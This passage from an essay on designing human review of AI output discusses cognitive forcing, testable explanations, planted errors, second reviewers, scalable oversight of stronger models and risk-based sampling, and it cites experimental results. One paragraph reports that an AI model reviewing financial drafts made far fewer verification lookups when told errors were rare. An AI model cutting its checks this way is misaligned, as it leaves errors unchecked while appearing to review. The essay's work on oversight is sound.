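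Gaube and colleagues suggest dividing oversight according to what each person can do. A radiologist can correct one patient's report, a system designer can watch for declining accuracy across thousands of reports and retrain the model, and a compliance officer can insist that the retraining happens. Each can then be responsible for the errors they can do something about. In Poland, job centre clerks could have been responsible for the answers they entered into the algorithm, and the ministry for the scoring method it had kept secret.

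## Designing the review task so that checking happens

Making reviewers answerable for errors gives them a reason to check the AI's answers, but it doesn't make checking easier. Employers and software designers can also change when the AI's answer appears, what comes with it, and how many items a reviewer has to get through. Changes to the task can backfire, as in the drone experiment, where people left with a single option felt less responsible for the crash.

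### Thinking before seeing the answer

Doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgments, a technique called cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to advice from AI. The study showed 199 online participants photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but for a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates.

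With the ordinary designs, participants saw the suggestion immediately. With the three forcing designs, they had to click a button to see it, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. The table combines the three forcing designs, whose results did not differ significantly, and covers only the first step, choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
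|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points, and forcing reduced that loss by 19 points. But their overall score barely changed, because forcing also made them less accurate when the AI was right. On meals where it was right, their accuracy was about 67% with forcing and 72% without it, according to a rough calculation from the averages. Forcing is therefore worthwhile only if accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

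Cognitive forcing works mainly by reducing the incentive to avoid effort. A reviewer who has to wait 30 seconds anyway saves less time by not thinking. But Buçinca and colleagues found a clear benefit only among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) notes similar findings in later work. Reviewers who skip checks because they dislike the effort may therefore benefit least.

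The claim that people dislike the designs that work best is based on a correlation. Participants who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. On average, participants found the forcing designs more complex, but they were almost as willing to use them as the other designs (3.62 out of 5, against 3.78), and the difference in willingness could easily be due to chance.

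Later tests have had mixed results. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10 had to wait 10 seconds after seeing its advice before they could decide. They over-relied less and made more accurate decisions, and sceptical people did not have to wait. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that showing only part of an explanation, so that people had to work out the rest, reduced over-reliance in route-finding and proofreading tasks. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from an AI's recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

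A trial with doctors is more discouraging. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal. Participants had read that the AI helping them was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants had to record their own answer before seeing the AI's.

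Accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. People who had answered first did no better overall, and in the last set they averaged 52%, compared with 65% for the others. The AI was always wrong by then and there were only two possible answers, so the group that answered first must have ended up agreeing with it on almost half of the recordings. Their first answers were not noticeably less accurate than before, but their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable.

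These participants had already made the effort to form a view, and then many of them gave it up. Forcing does little about that, because the problem is what people believe about the machine, and the advertised accuracy of 96% may have made it worse. The last set is unusual, however, because the researchers had also mismatched the sound and the picture, which may have confused people in other ways.

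Reviewers of longer AI work often see a plan before the finished product. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake that carried over into the draft. Some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

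People over-relied less with the assumption questions than with the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions. The paper's regression conflicts with its raw results. It gives people with the assumption questions lower odds of accurate feedback than people with none, although their raw accuracy was higher. It also reverses the raw results for the tasks with and without mistakes, so the analysis may have counted wrong answers as right ones. If it did, the assumption questions helped. Participants rated the two exercises together as the most helpful, although the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance, so reviewers' ratings of helpfulness are a poor basis for choosing a design.

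### Explanations that a reviewer can test

A bad explanation often makes a wrong answer more convincing, when it should reveal the error. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with responses from a fictional AI model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. Links to sources also increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

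People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these arose naturally, so those three explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations help when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out alone. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones, especially when the explanation was easier to follow. People also over-relied less when a correct answer paid more.

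This follows from the inequality when c falls. The less skilled reviewer in the first example gained 15 from a check that cost 20. An explanation that cut the cost to 10 would make the check worthwhile without more blame or training. An explanation that takes as long to verify as the task itself does not lower c, and if it sounds good, it may also lower the reviewer's estimate of p.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes that AI agents accompany every important choice with the condition under which they would have chosen differently. If a coding agent reports only that it kept the newer version of a file, the reviewer has to take its word for it. If the agent adds that the older version still refers to a deleted component, the reviewer can look for that reference in seconds. Lumbroso supports the proposal mostly with cases from personal experience, presented as illustrations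 rather than controlled evidence.

### Planted errors

Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and screeners then find out whether they spotted the weapons. An employer could plant errors in AI outputs in the same way, as long as someone removes them before anything goes out. This gives reviewers something to find and a more accurate idea of how much they miss. It also makes them accountable, because the employer can easily measure how many of the planted errors they catch.

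Planting errors can greatly increase a reviewer's incentive to check. A skilled reviewer who bears half the loss gains 15 from a check that costs 20, and so skips it. Suppose the employer plants errors in another 5% of files, and the reviewer counts the embarrassment of missing one as a loss of 200. Each check is then worth a further 0.05 × 0.6 × 200 = 6, which brings the total to 21, so the reviewer checks.

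There is little direct evidence on planting errors in an AI's output and giving feedback to the people who review it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those two points off, so an employer who plants obvious mistakes will overestimate how well reviewers do. The experts also only had to say how far they agreed, which is easier than overturning a result.

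The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more silent defects after getting feedback on their performance, but the alertness that followed a visible failure seemed to fade after one correct task. The study had no group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. If alertness fades that quickly, an employer would have to keep planting errors instead of running an occasional drill.

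Planted errors are also the most direct way to measure d, but a precise estimate requires many of them. If a reviewer catches 6 out of 10, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each independently find 60% of errors. Together they find 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. But if each checks only half of the items because the other is there, each finds 30%, and together they find 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%, which is less than the 60% that one reviewer would find by checking every item.

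Psychologists call this drop in effort social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes and made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Loafing may be why the 48 pairs in Skitka's second experiment did no better than the 48 people working alone. Both members of a pair were told to watch for problems, but only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a problem had to speak up. The co-pilot could instead leave both the watching and the responding to the pilot.

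The other reviewer can also be a machine. People in the balloon game sometimes left it to a toy robot to stop the balloon, and a lawyer may likewise skip checking citations that software has already checked. That is fine if the software catches the errors that matter, but a lawyer who doesn't check will not find out when it misses them.

Gaube and colleagues identified the same risk when they mapped out on paper how two designated overseers would supervise a hiring system, and they concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions. Employers could also hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second and separately count the errors each one catches, so that neither can rely on the other without being noticed.

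### Judging a model that knows more

Companies that train AI models need people to judge the models' answers, often on subjects where the model outperforms the judge. Scalable oversight is research into methods that would let a weaker judge, such as a person, reliably supervise a stronger AI. One obstacle is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A judge who expects the model to be right may interpret everything else to fit that expectation.

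In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, questioned an AI model they knew was usually right, and then answered again. The model's own answer was right on three of the four questions. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it.

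People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after questioning the model, spending about seven minutes on each question. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had simply accepted the model's answers. Reading arguments for both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, and it made the probabilities they gave for their answers less accurate.

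The researchers also told some participants about a £6 bonus, which had no detectable effect. Participants could earn the bonus only if the same model became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on similar questions after imitating their questioning, and nobody earned it. Because the reward was so remote, this result is only weak evidence about whether paying judges for correct answers would help.

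People answered correctly in 72 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from different replies. As in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, contradictions seem to be one of the few signs of error that people without expertise can use.

In a second experiment, people researched a model's answers online, some with research guidance from the same model. People with and without the guidance became more confident in the model's answers, even when those were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier work in which people working with a model had outscored both people alone and models alone. They concluded that the people had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked. Newer models have more of that knowledge, so people will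 probably add less to their answers.

### Two hundred items and ten errors

All of these remedies take time. For 200 items, a 30-second wait on each adds 100 minutes, and a 10-second pause adds 33. Spending seven minutes on each, as Recchia's participants did, would take more than 23 hours. Dealing with wrongly rejected outputs can take even longer. At the experts' rates from *EduPanel*, someone reviewing 200 items with ten errors would catch about four of the errors and wrongly reject 19 correct items.

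A reviewer can save time by checking fewer items more carefully. Suppose, for illustration, that a quick look takes two minutes and finds 30% of errors, a careful check takes five minutes and finds 60%, and each wrongly flags 10% of correct items. A warning sign, such as low confidence from the AI or an unusual type of case, identifies 50 risky items that contain seven of the ten errors. Under risk-based sampling, the reviewer carefully checks those 50 and another 30 chosen at random from the remaining 150.

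| Plan | Items checked | Time | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look at everything | 200 | 400 minutes | 3 | 19 |
| Careful check of everything | 200 | 1,000 minutes | 6 | 19 |
| Risk-based sampling | 80 | 400 minutes | 4.6 | 7 |

Sampling takes as long as a quick look at everything, but it finds about 50% more errors and raises far fewer false alarms. The result depends on the warning sign. If the sign were useless and the errors were spread evenly, sampling would find only 2.4 errors. Sampling beats the quick look only if the 50 risky items contain at least 37.5% of the errors.

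The 30 random checks find an error only about once every three batches, but without them nobody would learn that the warning sign had stopped working. They also catch some errors in ordinary-looking cases that reviewers would otherwise never see.

The reviewer should know that 14% of the risky items contain errors, not just that 5% of all items do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how a stated error rate affected an AI model reviewing financial drafts. Nine lookups were enough to check every figure in a draft. The true error rate was 30%, but the model made about seven fewer lookups per draft when its instructions put the rate at 3%. People may react differently, but the inequality predicts the same effect for anyone who believes the stated rate.

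Checking everything carefully is still the best of the three plans if each missed error is serious enough. It finds 1.4 more errors than sampling but takes 600 more minutes, or about seven hours per additional error. That time is worth spending to catch a wrong cancer diagnosis, but not to catch a mistagged photograph.

### When to remove the check

Under the sampling plan, 120 of the 200 items go out without any human check. An employer who still has the reviewer sign all 200 is falsely telling customers, patients or courts that a person checked every item. It would be more honest to record which items a person checked and say that software alone handled the rest.

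The same applies to a whole process if the reviewer lacks the time, skill or authority to change the result and the employer will not provide them. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two tests of successful oversight: people with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. Their participants failed the first test while the AI worked well, scoring 81% against its 90%, and failed the second once it broke down.

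A poor check catches some errors, but it can still be worse than none if other people become less careful because of it. Suppose ten errors would reach the public without a check. With a nominal check in place, the developers know that a person reviews everything, so they test less and let 10% more errors through, making 11. If the check catches 5% of those, 11 × 0.95 = 10.45 errors reach the public.

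Removing human review does not make a system safe, and companies that would save money by dropping it have an interest in finding it useless. They should first have to measure how well reviewers catch planted errors, and then show what will catch errors instead. For shell commands in Claude Code, an automated check did far better than the testers. For heart sounds, the replacement might be a hospital team that tracks the AI's accuracy across thousands of patients. If nothing can catch the errors and they would do serious harm, the employer should not use the AI for that decision, even if a person signs off on it.
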